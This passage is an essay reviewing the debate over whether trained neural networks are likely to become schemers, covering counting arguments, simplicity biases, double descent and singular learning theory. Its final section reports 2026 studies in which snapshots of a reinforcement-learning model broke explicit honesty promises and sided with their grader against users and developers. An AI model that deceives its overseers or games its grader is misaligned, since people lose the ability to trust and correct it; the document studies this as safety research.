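The calculation carries over to goals, again with invented numbers. Suppose that an aligned model needs g bits to specify the training objective as its goal. A schemer needs s bits of extra machinery for scheming, plus k bits for its own goal, which can be any of 2^k possibilities. Everything else is common to both models and drops out. The aligned model weighs 2^−g, and all the schemers together weigh

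2^k × 2^−(s+k) = 2^−s,

so the odds in favour of a schemer are 2^(g−s) to 1. If g is 50 and s is 30, they are 2^20 to 1, or about a million to one in favour of scheming. If g is 30 and s is 50, they are a million to one against. The huge number of goals open to a schemer, which gave the original argument its force, appears in neither result.

This calculation assumes that the aligned model has only one acceptable goal. A commenter pointed out to Hubinger that many goals might track the training reward closely enough without giving a model any reason to deceive, and Hubinger agreed that his formal version had ruled this out by assumption. If there were 1,024 such goals, each taking 50 bits to specify, the odds would fall from a million to one to about a thousand to one.

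So Hubinger's reply successfully defends counting arguments against the overfitting parody, but it doesn't show that schemers are likely. Their likelihood depends on g and s, and nobody in the debate had measured either.

### What SGD searches over

Belrose replied that none of this applies to neural networks. SGD adjusts the parameters of one arithmetic circuit whose structure, size and running time are fixed in advance, rather than searching through programs of different lengths. She took Hubinger to be relying on Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method that weights every possible program by its length and that no real computer could carry out. She was willing to grant that a Solomonoff inductor might produce schemers, and took this as a reason not to use it as a model of deep learning.

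Hubinger replied repeatedly that his point did not depend on Solomonoff induction. He had used it as a simple framework to show where the essay's reasoning went wrong, and he said it was easy to restrict it to algorithms of a fixed size. Belrose asked for an example. The count of 1,000-bit strings is one, and it shows that a fixed size is no obstacle in itself. But the count assumes that a short program leaves the remaining bits free to take any value, and it does not show whether simple algorithms leave a network's weights free in the same way.

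Hubinger also claimed that the essay's count did not correspond to any well-defined mathematical object. He was wrong about this, at least for the addition example, where the set of functions is finite and it is coherent to give each the same probability. Doing so is a very bad description of SGD, which is what Belrose and Pope had set out to show.

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who had read a draft of the essay, agreed with Hubinger that counting functions is the mistake, but complained that hardly anyone could have known Hubinger's argument was about something else. None of the dozens of people Turner had discussed the draft with had mentioned an argument about strings of bits. Hubinger doesn't mention one in the 2022 talk either, and his claim there that there is essentially one Christ makes no sense as a count of weight settings. Two neurons in the same layer can trade places,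 along with their connections, without changing what the network computes, so even one function corresponds to an enormous number of settings. Hubinger answered that he had presented the argument at a very high level in the talk. Others in the thread noted that he did speak of "bits", which suggests more than a count of functions.

In a memo posted on 5 March 2024, Turner wrote that a repaired argument would have to estimate how much of the space of possible weights leads to scheming. Until someone produced such an argument, he considered the matter settled and the existing arguments worth about zero as evidence. He limited this to models that developers pretrain and then adjust lightly with human feedback, and left aside systems they deliberately train to act as agents. Hubinger also thought deception unlikely in models trained purely to predict, so he and Turner disagreed less than their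 tone suggested.

More importantly, Hubinger said he would be happy to count over the actual space of weights, but that nobody understands it well enough to do so effectively. Turner said this was basically his position too. Belrose suggested starting from the neural network Gaussian process, a mathematical description of very wide networks with random weights. Hubinger called this exactly the sort of counting argument he likes, but said it is hard to draw conclusions about deception from such low-level properties. Belrose told him to make such an argument, since she had never seen one.

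Hubinger acknowledged that he had no airtight mathematical argument that deception is likely in neural networks, and that little good formal analysis had been written up. He defended the style of reasoning and expected experiments to settle the question. No one had produced a count over weights, and the two sides mostly disagreed about what to believe without one. Belrose and Pope saw no reason to take scheming seriously until someone produced such a count, while Carlsmith thought that ignorance about SGD's biases was itself a reason to worry.

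### What counting adds

Zack Davis, another writer on AI safety, later reviewed *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. He disliked much of its philosophy but thought the parallel with overfitting was important and underappreciated. He asked what counting adds once we weight goals by simplicity. We can infer that your lottery ticket will probably lose from the fact that most tickets lose, but only because every ticket has the same chance. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, we can be confident that its bias is close to 0.6, even though most conceivable guesses about the bias are wrong.

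Steven Byrnes, also an AI safety researcher, replied that counting and simplicity are two views of the same thing. A list of goals that includes "aardvark", "abacus" and so on is much longer than a list containing only "helpfulness", and "the goal is", followed by whatever happens to be in memory, is a shorter specification than "the goal is helpfulness". His reply puts the calculation for goals into words. It also answers Davis's question, because counting can matter even when every individual schemer is more complex than the aligned model. If g is 50, s is 30 and a schemer's goal takes 100 bits, each schemer takes 130 bits and the aligned model takes 50. Schemers as a class are still favoured by a million to one, because there are 2^100 of them.

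Byrnes's version needs a model that can take any goal and still do well in training. He argued that a powerful AI must already be able to plan far ahead and to deceive. Since we have assumed that training produced those abilities, their improbability is not evidence against scheming. In the notation above, s is small because a capable model already has most of the machinery. He conceded that deception takes extra computation, which is some evidence against it, and that we learn very little from counting if scheming is ruled out for other reasons. Davis lowered his rating of the essay in response, and said he had been assuming that networks have something more like a speed bias.

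Davis still defended the broader point against another participant, who maintained that on any reasonable weighting, the unwanted ways to generalize vastly outweigh the wanted ones. Davis pointed to the CoinRun agent that learned to go right instead of collecting the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of training episodes fixed the problem, although astronomically many strange rules would also have fitted those episodes. He asked why the argument does not also rule out image classifiers, or assistants that follow instructions in languages absent from their instruction training. Byrnes replied that the CoinRun agent was far too limited to scheme. That protects the argument for capable models, but it also means that successes with limited models are not evidence for or against it.

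### Bertrand's paradox

In May 2026 a post on the forum LessWrong used Bertrand's paradox to discuss the choice of weighting. The paradox concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The probability is 1/3 if we pick the chord's two endpoints at random on the circle, 1/2 if we pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. The answer depends on which quantity we treat as uniform, and "at random" does not specify one.

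The post's author argued that counting the possible goals of a future AI involves the same hidden choice. Reducing a complicated space of minds to a list of goals can distort sizes as badly as flattening the globe into a map. One critic replied that the choice hardly matters, because friendly goals take up a tiny share of almost any space we might choose. The author called this a counting argument about counting arguments. Another critic objected that the post's reasoning would rule out all probabilistic reasoning about new situations.

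The first critic then proposed counting every possible setting of the weights of a very large transformer, and argued that only a tiny fraction of the settings that give a superintelligence would give a friendly one. The author accepted this as a more reasonable starting point, but offered a parallel from biology. Of all the strings of DNA that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. A property that is very rare among the possibilities can therefore still be common among the results if the selection process favours it.

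The critic had already granted that almost all the work is in figuring out how training changes the starting odds. Unlike Belrose and Pope, the author accepted that counting arguments provide some evidence, though less the further they are from how developers train these systems.

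## What experiments show about the simplicity bias of trained networks

Both sides in the dispute over counting agreed that the answer depends on what SGD favours in practice. Hubinger's main evidence about this was double descent, and readers questioned it from the start.

### Double descent in ordinary training

Rohin Shah at first dismissed the results of Belkin and colleagues because their methods changed at the interpolation threshold. They used a single decision tree up to the threshold and averaged several trees beyond it, which is a familiar way to reduce error. Their neural networks below the threshold started from the weights of the next smaller network, while those above it were trained from scratch. When every network was trained from scratch, the test loss at the threshold was about 0.35 instead of 0.55, and Shah thought the small bump that remained could be noise. *Deep Double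 Descent* convinced him that the effect was real, though he still doubted that it occurs in networks trained normally, without deliberately wrong labels.

A commenter under *Inductive biases stick around* objected that the double descent curve appears only if developers train far longer than necessary. Most use early stopping, which ends training when error on held-out data stops improving, and then larger models simply do better. Shah added that powerful AI systems will probably have more data than they can fit. Even the largest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, underfitted its data. A system that can't fit its data never reaches the region where the second descent happens.

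These doubts have held up for language models. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, report that double descent generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size. They suggest the reason may be regularization, which here means anything that discourages complicated fits, including early stopping and SGD itself. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* notes that many large language models don't have more parameters than data points, which is closer to Shah's explanation.

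If regularization flattens the curve, an inductive bias is strong enough to prevent the peak. If the peak is instead missing because the models never reach the threshold, larger ones may do better just by fitting the data better, and Hubinger's 2019 argument doesn't apply to them.

Hubinger answered that the curve is only evidence about a bias, and that the bias can exist without the curve. An experiment in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (Cheng and Spiegel, November 2026) supports him. Cheng and Spiegel trained small convolutional networks of 13 different widths on CIFAR-10, after replacing 20 per cent of the labels with random ones. Networks trained by SGD showed the usual peak in test loss. Cheng and Spiegel then approximated a Bayesian average by sampling many settings of the weights, favouring those that fit the data and have a high probability under a fixed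 prior, and averaging the predictions. The test loss of this average had no pronounced peak.

The difference was larger when the labels were entirely random. The best possible prediction in that case gives each of the ten classes a probability of one tenth, for a loss of about 2.303. At one width near the threshold, the Bayesian average had that loss, while the SGD networks averaged 8.659.

A commenter had asked in 2019 whether double descent would survive this kind of averaging, and for these networks it mostly doesn't. The prior favoured the same kind of weights at every width, so a bias was present throughout without producing a peak. The peak seems to come largely from committing to a single fit when few are available. (The "compression" in the title concerns the cost of encoding data without knowing the source, and the paper does not measure the length of the networks' programs.)

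So Hubinger can't use double descent as evidence that language models have inductive biases, though its absence from them doesn't show that they lack such biases. This weakens the argument about deception less than it might, because that argument assumes that a schemer and an aligned model behave identically in training. No amount of the same training data can distinguish them, whether or not the network has passed any threshold.

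Image generators fit poorly with the idea that a persistent bias leads to good generalization. Diffusion models learn to remove noise from images, and they are trained on each image many times with different noise. In *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026), Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues trained diffusion models with 29,000 to 240 million parameters on up to 8,192 small photographs of faces. They found a double descent, but its peak moves to much larger networks as the number of noise patterns per image grows. In practice that number is around 2,000, so ordinary diffusion models are well before the peak, where test loss is already rising.

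Past the peak, the loss falls again but settles above its earlier minimum. The inductive bias of training still has its full effect there, but without regularization it pushes the network towards a function that memorizes and reproduces the training images. Large networks still did best when the researchers stopped training early.

### Why the second descent comes late

Shah also asked why a bias towards simplicity, if it causes the second descent, would help only after the network has fitted its data, since it should operate from the first step of training. Hubinger replied that training can reach more models as it goes on, and that its biases mostly break ties between models that fit equally well, of which there are few at the threshold. Shah was not persuaded, because developers often penalize large weights throughout training. Another participant pointed out that the curve in *Deep Double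 Descent* appears even without such a penalty.

A different answer is that the preferred solution takes longer to learn. *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* (Davies, Langosco and Krueger, 2023) describes a network as learning three kinds of pattern. The heuristics it learns first generalize well, the patterns it learns slightly more slowly overfit, and the patterns it learns slowest generalize well. The network ends up relying on the slowest patterns because its inductive biases favour them. The paper connects this with grokking, in which a network fits its training data perfectly, does badly on new data for a long time, and then suddenly generalizes.

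Their example is division modulo 97. The network soon learns that zero divided by anything is zero, so it solves a few new problems early on. It then memorizes the training examples, and only much later learns to divide. Davies and colleagues also found delayed generalization when they increased the size of the network instead of the training time.

Hubinger predicted that double descent would vanish if models became available in order of simplicity. According to Davies and colleagues, Heckel and Yilmaz (2020) adjusted the step sizes of different layers so that their learning curves lined up, and the double descent over training time disappeared. This result loosely fits Hubinger's prediction but doesn't test it, because Heckel and Yilmaz matched learning speeds rather than ordering models by simplicity.

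### Which simplicity networks favour

John Maxwell objected in 2019 that smoothness is not the same as a short description. He also argued that a correlation between the two wouldn't be enough to support the case for mesa-optimizers. Even if the smooth functions that SGD finds are usually compressible, as mesa-optimizers are, the two groups might not overlap. Maxwell did expect advanced AI to need a preference for short descriptions eventually, because removing redundancy is so useful, but he wasn't convinced that SGD has one.

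A theorem that another reader pointed out to Hubinger shows how much the choice of measure matters. It concerns wide networks with random weights that sort strings of n bits into two classes. For any given string, the nearest string that the network puts in the other class is on average at least

√(n / (2π ln n))

bit flips away. For strings of 1,000 bits that is about five flips. The theorem's authors describe this as a bias towards simple functions, but it is a bias towards smoothness. Consider the rule "is the number of ones odd?" It has a very short program, yet flipping any single bit changes the answer, so it is about as far from smooth as a function can be.

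Belrose and Pope held that networks favour low-frequency functions, whose output changes slowly as the input changes, and shallow computation, which needs few sequential steps. Both biases are also distinct from a preference for short programs. The first is close to Maxwell's smoothness. The second is a kind of speed bias, which would count against schemers.

Other experiments examined where the bias comes from. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger summarized work by Mingard and colleagues, who compared the probability that SGD produces a given trained model with the probability of getting that model by drawing weights at random and keeping only draws that perform well. The two probabilities were fairly similar. Hubinger concluded that most of the inductive bias comes from how weights map to functions, and little from the path SGD takes.

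Later experiments also suggest that SGD isn't essential. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* cites Geiping and colleagues (2021), who trained large image networks almost as well using the whole dataset at every step, without SGD's random batches. Chiang and colleagues (2022) guessed random weights until a network fitted its training data. These networks generalized about as well as ones trained by SGD. This suggests that, among weight settings that fit the data, those that generalize take up far more of the space than those that don't.

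The evidence on path dependence is more mixed than this suggests. Hubinger cited a study in which copies of one language model, fine-tuned on the same data, sometimes generalized in completely different ways. He also said that path dependence is especially common in reinforcement learning, where the same set-up can succeed on one run and fail on the next. Because he thought deception was most likely in reinforcement learning, this is a problem for the argument from simplicity, which needs low path dependence. For reinforcement learning, he would have to rely on his separate argument for the high path dependence case.

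The best evidence that trained networks have short descriptions comes from compression. If a weight can vary over a range twice as wide without harming performance, writing it down takes one bit less. A network in a flat region of weight space, where many weights can vary freely, therefore has a shorter description. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* reports that larger networks end up with fewer directions in weight space that the data constrain, which helps explain why they can be more compressible than smaller ones. The finding also partly fills a gap in Hubinger's reply to Belrose by suggesting that simpler solutions do leave more of a network's weights free.

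There is a theorem that connects compression with generalization. Suppose a model takes K bits to describe, given its architecture, and we train it on n independent examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on new data is at most

training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

With 50,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, a model that can be described in 1,000 bits has a true error at most 8.3 percentage points above its training error, and one that needs 10,000 bits at most 26 points above. Lotfi and colleagues used a bound of this kind to guarantee, with 95 per cent probability, that a network with millions of parameters has an error rate of at most 16.6 per cent on CIFAR-10.

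The theorem shows that networks with short descriptions generalize well, but Hubinger's 2019 footnote needed the converse, that networks that generalize well have short descriptions. That part of the argument therefore depends on the measurements of compressed size. These cover whole networks, where a saving of Carlsmith's 50 bits would be too small to detect.

Another weakness of flatness as a measure is that it depends partly on how a network stores an algorithm. In many networks, we can multiply one layer's weights by a constant and divide the next layer's by the same constant without changing the function the network computes. Doing so still changes the network's flatness.

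Architecture also affects what counts as short. One commenter under Hubinger's 2019 post noted that a search procedure is short in Python because a loop repeats the same few lines. A plain network uses each weight once per pass, so it needs separate weights for every round of the loop, and training has to discover each round independently. Transformers apply the same weights to every word but can't feed one round's result into the next within a pass. On this view, search may not be simple for these networks at all. (A language model that writes out its reasoning and reads it back does have a loop, so the point is weaker for current systems.)

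Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, offer a way to calculate how simplicity trades off against fit. They draw on singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that covers neural networks. For n training examples, each region of weight space gets a score of roughly

nℓ + c ln n,

and the region with the lowest score is the most probable. Here ℓ is the average loss at the best point in the region, and c (the local learning coefficient) measures complexity. Broader basins have a lower c.

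Suppose an aligned solution's loss is 0.001 lower than a misaligned one's, but its c is higher by 10. With 100,000 examples, its better fit counts for 100 points in its favor and its greater complexity counts for 115 against it, so the misaligned solution is more probable. With 200,000 examples, the figures are 200 and 122, so the aligned solution is more probable.

If the two have exactly the same loss, as a schemer and an aligned model would, the first term cancels and the simpler solution's advantage is 10 ln n, which keeps growing with more data. Each doubling of the dataset multiplies the odds in its favour by 2^10, or about a thousand. The belief that Hubinger set out to oppose in 2019 is therefore wrong for models with equal loss, at least in this theory. Although more data weakens the effect of a prior on the choice between models that fit differently, it strengthens the preference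 for broad basins when models fit equally well.

That is good support for the claim that inductive biases persist, but it doesn't show whether the schemer or the aligned model sits in the broader basin. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues discuss a simple misaligned solution with a somewhat higher loss, which isn't a schemer in Hubinger's sense. They also caution that SGD doesn't necessarily find the most probable weights in the Bayesian sense.

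### What reinforcement learning selects

The experiments above concern classifiers, arithmetic and whole-network compression. Two lines of work from 2026 come closer to goals.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied models that aim at whatever is rewarded by their grader, the automated process that scores their outputs. In training, such a model can look just like one that does what its developers intend. To tell the two apart, the researchers changed what models believed by fine-tuning two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and in the other the preferences are reversed. The researchers instilled these beliefs through training because a model might recognize a statement in its prompt as a test.

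Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The models were snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. A late snapshot broke its promise 87 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9 per cent when it believed the grader rewards honesty. For an early snapshot the figures were 40 and 24 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 points between the two snapshots.

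The pattern was similar across 14 coding evaluations that tested style, such as a preference for double quotes. As training went on, the models sided more with the grader against users and developers, while their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. In a separate test, Højmark and colleagues found that a model trained to cheat on its tests was far more sensitive to the grader's supposed preferences than the original model was, with a shift of 86 points compared with 33 for the original.

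This is hard to reconcile with part of Hubinger's 2022 talk. He thought a model was unlikely to care about the reward signal itself, because reward is usually complicated to specify in terms of what the model knows about the world. If o3's snapshots wanted approval for its own sake, a preference for simple goals did not prevent that. But they might have wanted approval in order to protect some other goal, which would make them schemers. Højmark and colleagues say their measure does not distinguish these cases, since both kinds of model change their behaviour when their beliefs about the grader change. The result therefore shows that reinforcement learning can produce such models, but not whether any of them scheme.

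Their explanation for the trend, which has little to do with description length, is that working out what the grader will reward scores well in many environments, so more training makes a model more likely to adopt this strategy. *Physics of RL* makes the same idea more precise with a toy mathematical model, in which reward-seeking can start out very improbable and still dominate after training if the training environments are diverse enough. The boundary between the cases where it dominates and those where it doesn't is nearly a straight line on a logarithmic plot. This means that if reward-seeking starts out less probable by a given factor, diversity has to increase by a roughly fixed factor to make up for it. An initial bias of the kind that Hubinger and Carlsmith argued about can then matter less than the choice of environments.

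*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies how traits spread when training doesn't reward them directly. It uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which in its simplest form is

change in a trait's frequency = Cov(reward, trait) / average reward.

Suppose half of a model's answers involve thinking about the grader, and that those answers receive an average reward of 0.6 while the others receive 0.4. The covariance between the trait and the reward is 0.05, and the average reward is 0.5. If training reinforces answers in proportion to reward, the trait's share rises by 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, from 50 to 60 per cent. In the paper's toy experiment, a trait that did not affect the reward became more common when it was positively correlated with the quality that did, became less common when the correlation was negative, and could not spread if no answer displayed it.

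Apollo Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* on 3 December 2026 with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The paper introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers want to replace the qualitative arguments that dominate this subject with quantities that both sides can test. One of the researchers, Buck Shlegeris, came up with the Bible analogy in Hubinger's talk.

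These tools work better for reward-seeking than for the scheming in Hubinger's low path-dependence case. In that case, schemers and aligned models earn exactly the same reward, so the covariance between scheming and reward is zero, and reward makes scheming neither more nor less likely. In the high path-dependence case, however, he argues that a model that becomes deceptive early will outperform one whose goals are still only roughly right. That would make the covariance positive, which researchers could in principle measure during training.
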